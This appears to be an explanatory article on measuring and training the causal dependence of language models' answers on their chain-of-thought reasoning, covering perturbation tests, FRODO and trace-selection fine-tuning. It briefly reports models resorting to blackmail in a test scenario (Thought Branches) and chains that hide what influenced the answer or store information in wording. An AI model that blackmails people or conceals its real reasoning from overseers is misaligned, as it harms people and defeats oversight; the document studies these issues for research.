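# Training Language Models on the Causal Effect of Their Reasoning Steps

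## Reasoning traces and the tests of whether answers depend on them

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Models tend to answer arithmetic, logic and other multi-step questions more accurately when they first write out intermediate steps. This text is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and its steps are usually its sentences or lines. Many people read a trace as an explanation of the answer.

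Nothing in the mechanism guarantees that this reading is right. The model generates its answer from both the question and the trace, and the probability of an answer may vary with either. For example, a model asked which country has Canberra as its capital may write that Canberra lies inland between Sydney and Melbourne, that planners chose the site as a compromise between the two cities, and that the country is therefore Australia. But "Canberra" and "Australia" occur together so often in training text that the question alone determines the answer. The model would most likely still answer Australia if the trace were deleted or named Toronto instead of Sydney, which would show that the answer does not depend on the trace, even though the trace is true and relevant.

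Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published in 2023 by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, uses Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier definition, under which faithful reasoning "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nobody has an independent record of that process to compare with the trace, so researchers usually measure something narrower called causal dependence, which is how much the answer, or its probability, changes when someone perturbs the trace by deliberately deleting, truncating, corrupting, replacing or reordering its steps. If $q$ is the question, $r$ the trace and $a$ the answer, the answer does not depend on the trace at all when $p(a \mid q, r)$ stays the same whatever replaces $r$. Causal dependence is only a proxy for faithfulness, since a trace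 can influence an answer and still leave out part of what produced it.

### The four tests of Lanham and colleagues

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all at the AI company Anthropic, perturbed traces in four ways. In their example, the question is what 5! (five factorial) equals, and the trace contains the expansion 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, the product 120 and the conclusion that the answer is 120.

Early answering tests cut the reasoning trace short and require the model to give its final answer immediately. The researchers cut every trace after each sentence in turn, starting with no trace, and counted how often the model gave the same answer as it did with the full trace. In the illustration, a model given only the first line answers 50.

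In the adding-mistakes test, a second language model rewrites one sentence of the trace to include an error (the product becomes 100). The original model then writes a new continuation from that sentence and answers. Like early answering, this tests for post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning produced after the conclusion was already certain.

In the paraphrasing test, by contrast, rewording a faithful trace should not change the answer. A language model without access to the question rewords the trace's opening sentences, and the original model continues from there. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the original model had been storing useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a human reader would miss it.

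The filler-token test replaces the whole trace with ellipses. A longer input gives a model more computation before it answers, so if the ellipses alone raised accuracy, the benefit of the written steps might come from calculation that they don't show.

The team ran these tests on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with 100 sampled traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences. Dependence varied widely by task. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. To score each task, the researchers plotted agreement with the original answer against the share of the trace supplied and took the area over the curve, which is zero if the cuts never change the answer. AQuA scored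 0.44 under early answering and 0.52 under adding mistakes, while the easiest science set scored 0.02 and 0.07.

How much answers depended on the trace had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, writing out steps raised accuracy by only one point, from 42% to 43%, yet answers there depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except AQuA. Filler tokens did not improve accuracy and paraphrasing the steps barely reduced it, so for this model neither extra computation during the added tokens nor information hidden in the wording explained the benefit of the steps. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. The authors suspected that a more capable model can often answer confidently without the steps.

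These results are three years old and come from a model that wrote four sentences of reasoning, whereas current reasoning models may write thousands of tokens, so the percentages are out of date. The tests are still used, but in different forms. In 2026, one group tested early answering by cutting a third of the trace, and another by keeping the first 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the steps. "Early answering" scores from different papers may therefore not be on the same scale.

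### One problem under five perturbations

A small problem shows what the perturbations do. A baker makes 6 trays of 8 rolls, throws away 3 burnt ones, packs the rest equally into 5 bags and charges 2 dollars a roll. How much does a bag cost? The model writes four steps and answers 18:

1. Six trays of 8 rolls make 6 × 8 = 48 rolls.
2. Without the 3 burnt ones, 48 − 3 = 45 rolls remain.
3. Each of the 5 bags holds 45 ÷ 5 = 9 rolls.
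4. At 2 dollars a roll, a bag costs 9 × 2 = 18 dollars.

The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. The last column is the natural log of the original probability, 0.95, minus the natural log of the new probability.

| Perturbation | Steps after it | Probability of "18" | Most likely answer | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | as written | 0.95 | 18 | 0 |
| Truncation after step 2 | none | 0.60 | 18 | 0.46 |
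| Truncation after step 1 | none | 0.20 | 19.20 | 1.56 |
| Deletion of step 2 | held fixed | 0.93 | 18 | 0.02 |
| Deletion of step 2 | regenerated | 0.94 | 18 | 0.01 |
| Corruption of step 2 to "48 − 3 = 40" | held fixed | 0.90 | 18 | 0.05 |
| Corruption of step 2 to "48 − 3 = 40" | regenerated | 0.05 | 16 | 2.94 |
| Replacement of step 2 by "A week has 7 days" | held fixed | 0.92 | 18 | 0.03 |
| Replacement of step 2 by "A week has 7 days" | regenerated | 0.04 | 19.20 | 3.17 |
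| Reordering to steps 3, 1, 4, 2 | none to regenerate | 0.80 | 18 | 0.17 |

Truncation after step 1 forces the model to do three operations at once, and it leaves out the burnt rolls (48 ÷ 5 × 2 = 19.20). Deleting step 2 has almost no effect either way. If the later steps stay in place, step 3 still contains the 45, and if the model continues from step 1 itself, it writes the subtraction again. The corrupted step does no harm as long as step 4 still ends in 18, but when the model writes its own continuation, it goes from 40 rolls to 8 to a bag and an answer of 16 dollars. After the remark about the week, the model in this example continues as though the second step were done and divides 48 by 5. Reordering removes nothing, so any drop comes from the broken sequence alone.

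### A changed answer or a drop in probability

Every later method has to make two choices. The first, shown in the table, is between recording whether the answer changed, as Lanham and colleagues did, and recording how far its probability fell. When the reasoning is truncated after step 2, the answer is still 18, so a yes-or-no score is zero, although the model gives 18 a much lower probability.

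*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses the drop in log-probability, $\log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r')$, where $r'$ is the perturbed trace. A score of $s$ means the original answer has become $e^s$ times less likely. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions. It normalizes the probabilities over the answer options and subtracts them directly, so the score lies between −1 and 1. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) compares the whole distribution over answers before and after the edit using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

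These scores can disagree. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 is 0.35 in probability and 0.46 in log-probability. A fall from 0.02 to 0.002 is only 0.018 in probability but 2.3 in log-probability, so the logarithm gives great weight to answers that were improbable from the start. Log-probability drops also differ in scale from one question to the next, so Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, rank the responses to each question by their drops instead of using the raw numbers as a reward. They also point out a problem with the yes-or-no score: if a question has several right answers, a change may only be a switch from one right answer to another. However, the yes-or-no score needs no access to the model's probabilities, and it records what a user would notice.

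### Regenerated or fixed continuations

The second choice is whether to keep the steps after the perturbed one fixed or have the model rewrite them. If they are fixed, the model answers from the original trace with one step altered, which measures the direct effect of that step's text on the answer. Rewriting them measures the total effect, which also includes any effect the step has through later steps.

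Keeping the rest of the chain fixed isolates the effect of one step, but the measured effect is usually very small. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering a single step and leaving the rest intact had no notable effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model could recover the correct answer from other steps. Steps 3 and 4 of the baker's problem are redundant in this way. Lanham and colleagues had encountered the problem earlier. Their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps of the trace, so paraphrasing the complete trace would have revealed the answer, and they regenerated the ending instead.

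When a model regenerates the reasoning after a falsified step, it can carry the error forward or correct it. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, with one equation falsified, and had them finish. Accuracy fell from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, from 99% to 92% for GPT 5.2, and from 99% to 96% for Qwen3 235B. In one problem, the falsified line read 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT 4o-mini halved the 54 to answer 27 instead of 28. In another, Gemini 3 Flash flagged a typo in the partial solution, recomputed the figure and got the right result. An unchanged answer after regeneration can therefore mean either that the model ignored the step or that it noticed and corrected the error. The opening steps came from the benchmark's solutions, not the models' own traces, which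 may make the errors easier or harder to spot than errors in a model's own writing.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the traces of reasoning models in a test scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences written by hand, or copied from another model or another trace, hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Resampling until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning in its own words had much larger effects, in some cases ending the blackmail completely. Ideas the researchers removed often reappeared later in the trace, so they counted how many times they had to resample before an idea no longer came back. Regenerating the trace after a single edit can therefore understate a step's effect.

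*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) suppresses a reasoning step by adjusting the model's parameters, then takes an answer directly from the reasoning so far. Because the model generates no later steps, changes in the reasoning path cannot obscure the step's effect. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) instead corrupts a step and re-runs the continuation many times, counting the step as important if a formerly correct solution keeps failing. Repeated runs make the result less dependent on chance in a single sample, but they require more computation, and the paper applied the procedure to only ten questions.

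Swaroop and colleagues measured the effect of replacing a reasoning step both with the later steps fixed and with them regenerated, and they ran truncation on the same models. For the comparison version of Qwen3-8B, which they had fine-tuned on final answers only, replacing a GSM8K step with an irrelevant fact lowered the log-probability of the answer by an average of 0.43 with the later steps fixed and 0.58 with them regenerated. Truncation lowered it by 3.47, making the original answer about 32 times less likely, compared with about 1.5 times for a replaced step with the later steps fixed. They describe the fixed version as the more conservative, which holds for this model. But for Mistral-7B on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, the drop was 2.05 with the later steps fixed and 1.04 with them regenerated, perhaps because the model could recover from the replacement when it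 rewrote the later steps. Neither version consistently gives the lower score, so a dependence score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

### From a test to a training signal

Training on such tests, rather than only reporting their results, matters because people read traces to check models. They may look for the step where a calculation went wrong, or for signs that the model took a shortcut or intends something it should not. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, identify two assumptions behind this practice. The first is that the trace causally affects the answer, and the second is that it is explicit enough for an outsider to reach the same answer from it. If the first assumption is false, a reader may approve a sound argument that did not contribute to the answer. Common training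 methods do not by themselves ensure that the trace affects the answer, and three of them recur in the work on causal dependence.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce chosen example texts. The loss for each token in an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, given the question and the tokens before it, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of these losses. Researchers usually use a perturbation test to select or weight the examples, favoring traces on which the answer depended strongly, and the model learns to write more text of that kind.

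Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same question, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $x$ is the question, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before training, $\beta$ a constant and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, faster than the rejected one does. Here a test can decide which of two traces counts as preferred. DPO then has an explicit example of what to avoid, which plain SFT lacks.

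Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method, so the model learns from scores on its own output and needs no example texts. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the loop: the model generates several responses to each question, each response receives a reward, the algorithm normalizes the rewards within the group, and an update makes the better responses more likely. Normalizing commonly means subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The usual reward is the outcome reward, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If five of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct response scores about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. All five correct responses are reinforced equally, including any whose trace had no bearing on the answer. If all eight are correct,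 every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A second reward for causal dependence, which Yu and colleagues build from early answering, breaks these ties in favor of the responses whose answers depend on their traces.

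## Training on counterfactual reasoning chains (FRODO)

FRODO is a method for training small language models so that their answers follow from the reasoning they receive. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Making Reasoning Matter*, after measuring how much the answers of twelve language models depended on a chain of thought. They define reasoning faithfulness as how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to reach a correct answer. This definition mixes causal dependence with accuracy, which affects how to read most of their results because they measure dependence as a loss of accuracy.

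### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause produces an outcome. A drug might prevent heart attacks by lowering blood pressure, and it might also do so in some other way. Blood pressure is the mediator here. The effect that passes through the mediator is the indirect effect, and the effect that bypasses it is the direct effect. Paul and colleagues treat the question as the cause $X$, the reasoning chain as the mediator $R$ and the answer as the outcome $Y$. A question can affect the answer through the chain or directly, as when a model already associates Canberra with Australia.

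To measure the two effects, the researchers need a second question. In their example, the original question $X_0$ is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered question $X_1$ is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Neptune. Each question has its own chain. $R_0$ describes Poseidon as the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan as the Roman god of fire, and $R_1$ describes Neptune as a sea god whose role resembles Poseidon's. The answer to $X_0$ after reading $R_0$ is $Y_{00}$. Swapping only the chain gives $Y_{01}$, the answer to $X_0$ after reading $R_1$, and swapping only the question gives $Y_{10}$, the answer to $X_1$ after reading $R_0$. The two effects are

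$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{01}], \qquad \text{DE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{00} - Y_{10}].$$

In practice, the indirect effect (IE) and the direct effect (DE) are both differences in accuracy over a test set. Accuracy has to be scored against the correct answer to the original question, since otherwise a model that correctly answered the altered question would show no direct effect. A large IE means that the answer depends strongly on the reasoning chain, and a large DE means that it depends strongly on the question itself.

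When a model is given a chain written for a different question, a wrong answer can add to the indirect effect. In the baker's problem, suppose the altered question has 8 burnt rolls instead of 3. Its chain goes from 48 rolls to 40, then to 8 in each bag and a price of 16 dollars. A model that receives the original question with this chain adds to the indirect effect if it answers 16, but not if it notices the discrepancy and gives the correct answer, 18.

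### Measurements on twelve models

The researchers used 500 questions from StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts), 300 from GSM8K and 175 from a causal understanding dataset. GPT-4 rewrote the StrategyQA and causal questions so that the correct answer changed. For GSM8K, the researchers replaced the numbers automatically. They then discarded invalid or poor rewrites by hand.

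They measured what they call natural effects by giving GPT-4 and ChatGPT chains that each model had written itself. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters often cannot write coherent chains, so these models received chains written by GPT-4, which gives controlled effects. They tested ChatGPT both ways. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Author of the chains | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
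|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | itself | 40.0 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | itself | 15.3 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GPT-4 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | GPT-4 | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4 | 21.2 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | GPT-4 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 4.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | GPT-4 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |

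The paper's best-known figure is that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given a contradicting chain. This matches the average of its indirect effects on the three tasks (40.0, 21.0 and 29.1). However, an indirect effect is a fall in accuracy, which doesn't include switches from one wrong answer to another, so the share of changed answers could be higher.

The GSM8K results are another case in which a model still reached correct answers because it corrected its chain. GPT-4 solved 81.1% of the problems with its own chains and about 60%, a fall of 21 points, with chains containing the wrong numbers. ChatGPT fell from 70.1% to about 14%. Paul and colleagues examined GPT-4's responses and found that it judged the altered steps incorrect and then wrote correct ones. Measured by the indirect effect, GPT-4 is less faithful than ChatGPT on this task because it caught the errors.

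They also suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its responses, may discourage faithful reasoning. Results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat support this, since its indirect effects were far smaller than those of LLaMA-2-7B, the version without RLHF. ChatGPT's results support it only on StrategyQA and the causal questions, since on GSM8K its indirect effect was more than three times its direct effect. Indirect effects were generally larger for models trained on instructions or written reasoning, such as Flan-T5.

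The indirect effect also shrank as problems got longer. On GSM8K problems with two reasoning steps, it was about 66 points for both ChatGPT and LLaMA-3-70B. With six steps, it was 21 points for ChatGPT and 37.5 for LLaMA-3-70B. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that longer reasoning is less faithful. But an accuracy difference cannot exceed the model's starting accuracy, and models usually solve fewer of the longer problems, so part of the decline may come from how the effect is measured.

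All these models are now several generations old. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) reports a related experiment on twelve openly available reasoning models, using 7,186 questions across seven tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for each question, and the tested model had to continue from it as its own reasoning. To count as faithful on a question, a model had to meet two conditions. Its reasoning and answer had to take a consistent position, or explain any switch, both with and without the planted argument, and the argument had to change the position of the reasoning or the answer. The researchers judged 49.7% of outputs unfaithful, mostly because of inconsistent positions. Under this definition, a model that points out the planted flaw and returns to its original position still fails because its position hasn't changed, so the problem with GPT-4's corrections remains.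 Math and code had the most failures. In comparisons within model families, adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning could reduce faithfulness even where accuracy held up, which fits the earlier suspicion about RLHF, although the training objectives differ.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies mediation analysis to planted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a particular option. The hint is the cause and the chain is again the mediator. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains did not mention it, in every combination of model, dataset and hint type. Yet some of these chains carried part of the hint's effect to the answer. An indirect effect can therefore be large even when the chain does not mention what influenced it.

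### The inference module

FRODO consists of two small models, trained separately. The inference module reads the question and writes a reasoning chain. The reasoning module reads both and gives the answer.

Both of FRODO's modules learn from chains that a larger model wrote. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) wrote the correct chains, and Paul and colleagues kept only the questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. A larger model also wrote two kinds of incorrect chain, after seeing a few examples that the researchers had written by hand. A counterfactual chain changes the facts so that they lead to a different answer, and an irrelevant chain contains facts that don't help answer the question. This produced 5,492 chains of each type for StrategyQA and 20,138 for OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

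The inference module is trained with SFT and then with DPO, where the correct chain $r_w$ for question $x$ is the preferred response and an incorrect chain $r_l$ is the rejected one. The frozen copy in the DPO loss is the model after SFT, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Paul and colleagues describe the loss's implicit reward as causal, but the loss compares only chains, not answers. It trains the module to write correct, relevant chains, while the reasoning module determines whether an answer depends on them.

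One training example uses the Poseidon question. In the preferred chain, Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea, earthquakes and horses, and Vulcan is the Roman god of fire, metalworking and the forge. The counterfactual chain is identical until its end, where Vulcan is the god of the sea. Because the two chains differ so little, the module has to learn which claim about Vulcan is true, and preferring relevant-sounding text is not enough. An irrelevant chain is probably easier to reject.

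DPO can train on damaged reasoning without testing whether the damage changes the answer. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) made rejected steps by replacing every digit in a correct solution step with a random one, so that "48 − 3 = 45" might become "17 − 9 = 52". They checked only that the new step differed from the original. On GSM8K, their method raised Falcon2-11B's accuracy from 54.7% to 58.9%, compared with 55.4% for SFT alone. They aimed to improve accuracy and did not measure whether the answers depended more on the steps.

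### The reasoning module

The reasoning module minimizes a weighted sum of a language model loss, a counterfactual loss and a margin-ranking loss. The language model loss is the ordinary SFT loss. It rewards the correct answer $y_w$ after the correct chain:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x, r_w).$$

For the Poseidon item, the module learns to answer "no" after the chain in which Vulcan is the god of fire. It could reduce this loss without using the chain, by learning that the answer to this question is "no".

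The counterfactual loss removes that shortcut. It rewards the answer $y_l$ that the counterfactual chain supports:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(y_l \mid x, r_l).$$

When the chain calls Vulcan the god of the sea, the module has to answer "yes". The same question now has two target answers, and only the chain determines which one is right.

The margin-ranking loss compares the scores of the correct answer after each chain. Let $h(x, r, y)$ be the logit of answer $y$, the raw score that a model computes before converting scores to probabilities. The indirect effect for one item is

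$$\text{IE} = h(x, r_w, y_w) - h(x, r_l, y_w),$$

and the paper gives the loss as $\max(0,\; t \cdot \text{IE} + m)$, with $t = 1$ and a margin $m = 1$. Minimizing this expression would push the indirect effect down to −1, which contradicts the stated aim of making the gap as large as possible. The intended formula is presumably $\max(0,\; m - \text{IE})$. To take invented numbers, if "no" has a logit of 4.0 after the fire chain and 3.5 after the sea chain, the indirect effect is 0.5 and the corrected loss is also 0.5. Once the second logit falls to 3.0 or below, the loss is zero and training stops widening the gap.

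Together, the last two losses train the module to follow the chain, even when a false premise in it leads to a false answer. GPT-4 did the opposite with the altered GSM8K steps. With FRODO, readers should be able to trace an error in the answer to an error in the chain. However, the module loses a chance to correct mistakes, so FRODO's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the chains that the inference module writes.

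### Accuracy

Paul and colleagues tested FRODO on StrategyQA, OpenBookQA, QuaRel (two-option questions about physical relationships, such as whether lighter cars go faster) and QASC (eight-option science questions). The models were T5-large, with 770 million parameters, T5-3B, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The main baseline also has two models, one trained to write GPT-3's chains and one trained to answer from them, both by SFT alone. The table shows the percent accuracy of this baseline and then of FRODO.

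| Model | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 63.6 → 68.4 | 77.7 → 83.4 | 65.5 → 70.2 | 59.4 → 64.2 |
| T5-3B | 65.1 → 82.1 | 84.2 → 93.5 | 73.3 → 80.1 | 72.0 → 75.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 79.4 → 81.5 | 68.4 → 73.5 | 62.8 → 71.4 | 54.6 → 63.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2 → 81.9 | 70.8 → 78.2 | 83.5 → 84.9 | 70.1 → 72.3 |

FRODO is ahead in all sixteen comparisons, by 1.4 to 17 points. The paper's introduction reports a gain of only 2 to 3 points, and its results section reports an average gain of 4.1 points for T5-large, but the T5-large gains in its table average 5.0 points.

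FRODO's lead over the strongest alternatives is smaller. On OpenBookQA with T5-large, FRODO reached 70.2%, while Rainier, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write helpful knowledge, reached 69.7%. With T5-3B, FRODO reached 80.1%, while Crystal, which uses reinforcement learning for both the chain and the answer, reached 78.3%.

The researchers also removed one component at a time from the T5-large version. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points without DPO, 3.1 without the counterfactual loss and 2.8 without the margin-ranking loss. DPO's modest contribution is consistent with a manual check of 100 chains. On QuaRel, 77% of the chains were relevant after DPO, compared with 74% after SFT alone. On OpenBookQA, the figures were 59% and 54%.

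FRODO improved accuracy only slightly on unfamiliar tasks. T5-3B models trained on OpenBookQA and tested on StrategyQA scored 69.4% with FRODO and 67.6% without it. Models trained on QASC scored 56.2% with FRODO and 53.2% without it. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so guessing would get about half of them right, and the QASC models had learned little that carried over.

### Dependence after training

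To test whether the reasoning module followed its chain, Paul and colleagues gave it counterfactual chains written by GPT-4 and computed the controlled indirect effect. On StrategyQA, the effect was 32.2 points for the SFT baseline and 39.9 for FRODO, and on QuaRel it was 29.2 and 31.2. Without the counterfactual loss, FRODO's effect fell to 34.6 on StrategyQA and 28.7 on QuaRel, slightly below the QuaRel baseline. Without the margin-ranking loss, it fell to 36.2 and 30.6. The counterfactual loss therefore accounts for most of the gain, which is expected because it trains the module on nearly the same task as the test.

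The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because FRODO started from higher accuracy and so had more to lose. The paper gives only the differences for this test, but they can be roughly compared with the T5-3B accuracies in the table above. On StrategyQA, FRODO's 39.9 points are about 49% of its 82.1% accuracy, and the baseline's 32.2 points are also about 49% of its 65.1%. On QuaRel the shares are 33% and 35%. The comparison is rough because these accuracies come from the modules' own chains, while the test used GPT-4's. It suggests that much of the larger effect came from FRODO answering more questions correctly to begin with.

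A model can show a large indirect effect without reasoning. The researchers noticed that in multiple-choice tasks the chains often contain the answer, and that the SFT baseline learned to copy it. Copying makes the final answer depend causally on the chain as much as working through the steps would.

The FRODO paper also uses leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), which measures how much better a second model can predict the first model's answer when it sees the chain as well as the question. On StrategyQA, FRODO scored 35.4 and the SFT baseline 31.3. A high LAS score shows that a chain is informative about the answer, but a chain written afterward to justify the answer could also score well.

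### Limits

FRODO shows that a small model can learn to rely on reasoning written by a separate model. This is easier to achieve than making a model rely on its own reasoning, and in most current systems the same model writes the reasoning and the answer. The experiments are also limited to models of at most 7 billion parameters and to fairly short reasoning chains, mostly about commonsense and science. In a supplementary test on the math benchmark GSM8K, FRODO raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B from 17.8% to 21.1% and that of Mistral-7B from 40.4% to 44.6%.

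The method needs a larger model to write both correct and counterfactual chains, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge can be expensive, and DPO adds a second round of training. Swaroop and colleagues object that the method relies on people to filter the generated text, which does not scale. Paul and colleagues describe hand filtering only for the altered questions in the mediation analysis. They selected the training questions by checking whether GPT-3.5 answered correctly, which needs no human judgment. People did write the example chains for the prompts.

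A model can also follow a chain that is false. In one printed example, the question is whether the Illuminati card game is still popular. The module trained with DPO wrote that the game came out in the 1980s and ended in the 1990s, and FRODO answered "no", which is correct. According to the reference chain, however, the latest edition dates from 2007.

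## Choosing fine-tuning examples by truncating or pruning the reasoning

A simpler approach than FRODO's is to have a model write its own traces, run a perturbation test on each one, and use the results to build an ordinary SFT dataset. The test affects only which text the model trains on, not the loss. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, selected traces that the answer depended on strongly, hoping that the model would rely more on its reasoning. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removed unnecessary steps, hoping for shorter traces that still led to the right answer.

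### Scoring each trace by early answering

Early answering, as Lanham and colleagues used it, gives one score for a whole dataset. Ley and colleagues needed a score for every trace, so they added the reasoning steps to the question one at a time and recorded the probability of the model's final answer after each addition. The score is still the area over the curve, but the curve plots this probability instead of the share of unchanged answers. A trace scores high if its answer stays improbable until late in the reasoning.

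In the baker's problem, with invented numbers, the probability of "18" might be 0.10 without any trace and 0.20, 0.60, 0.93 and 0.95 after each of the four steps. If straight lines join the points, the area over the curve gives a score of 0.44. For a model that can already solve the problem without a trace, the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.95, which would give a score of 0.07.

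A score built on raw probabilities also rises when the model is merely unsure. If "18" had a probability of 0.5 at every trace length, the steps would have no effect, yet the area over the curve would be 0.5. Subtracting the starting probability would fix this. Counting changed answers, as Lanham and colleagues did, mostly avoids the problem.

### Building the training sets

Ley and colleagues generated either one trace per question, with the model always choosing the most probable token, or ten randomly sampled traces, keeping the one with the highest score. They then trained on either all the questions or only a top-scoring percentage of them. This produced four training sets, and a second version of each left out traces with wrong answers. The set with one trace generated for every question involves no selection by score, so it shows what fine-tuning does without the test.

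They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but errors in OpenAI's interface prevented them from fine-tuning GPT-4. The benchmarks were AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. For comparison, they trained each model on questions and correct answers with no reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the early-answering score, then the accuracy in percent.

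| Training data | GPT-3.5, AQuA | GPT-3.5, LogiQA | GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | Llama, AQuA | Llama, LogiQA | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 / 60 | 0.40 / 47 | 0.30 / 64 | 0.61 / 43 | 0.41 / 38 | 0.23 / 56 |
| Correct answers only | 0.65 / 60 | 0.38 / 38 | 0.35 / 83 | 0.68 / 43 | 0.65 / 44 | 0.23 / 75 |
| One trace, all questions | 0.62 / 57 | 0.49 / 46 | 0.29 / 65 | 0.62 / 45 | 0.48 / 42 | 0.27 / 51 |
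| One trace, top questions | 0.62 / 58 | 0.51 / 43 | 0.32 / 63 | 0.63 / 43 | 0.44 / 45 | 0.31 / 55 |
| Best of ten, all questions | 0.66 / 61 | 0.48 / 45 | 0.36 / 61 | 0.67 / 50 | 0.45 / 43 | 0.28 / 53 |
| Best of ten, top questions | 0.64 / 58 | 0.51 / 45 | 0.35 / 62 | 0.61 / 39 | 0.44 / 40 | 0.27 / 50 |

The accuracies have an error margin of about 5 points, roughly what a 100-question test would give, and the scores have a margin of 0.01 to 0.03.

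The clearest gain was GPT-3.5's on LogiQA, where its score rose from 0.40 to 0.51. But training on unselected traces already raised the score to 0.49, so choosing the traces by early answering added at most 0.02. Counting the versions without wrong answers, 48 comparisons were made between a model trained on traces and the same model before fine-tuning. Ten showed a statistically significant increase in score, where chance alone would produce about one, and six of those ten were GPT-3.5 on LogiQA. Llama improved significantly with only one training set on each benchmark, a different set each time, and on LogiQA that was the unselected set.

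Most of the changes in accuracy are within the error margin. Ley and colleagues report a drop of about 20% on TruthfulQA, but only relative to the models trained on correct answers, which had improved greatly. The versions trained on traces scored between 61% and 67% for GPT-3.5, up or down from 64% before training, and between 50% and 61% for Llama, up or down from 56%.

The strangest result in the table is Llama's score of 0.65 on LogiQA after training on answers alone. Training on reasoning traces never raised its LogiQA score above 0.48, and it is hard to see how a model would learn to rely on reasoning from examples that contain none. Training on answers alone may have made Llama less certain of its answers, which would raise the score whether or not it used the reasoning steps.

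### Results beyond the training data

Ley and colleagues conclude that the gains did not generalize across benchmarks, meaning that a selection rule that helped on one benchmark often failed on another. They do not report training a model on one benchmark and testing it on another.

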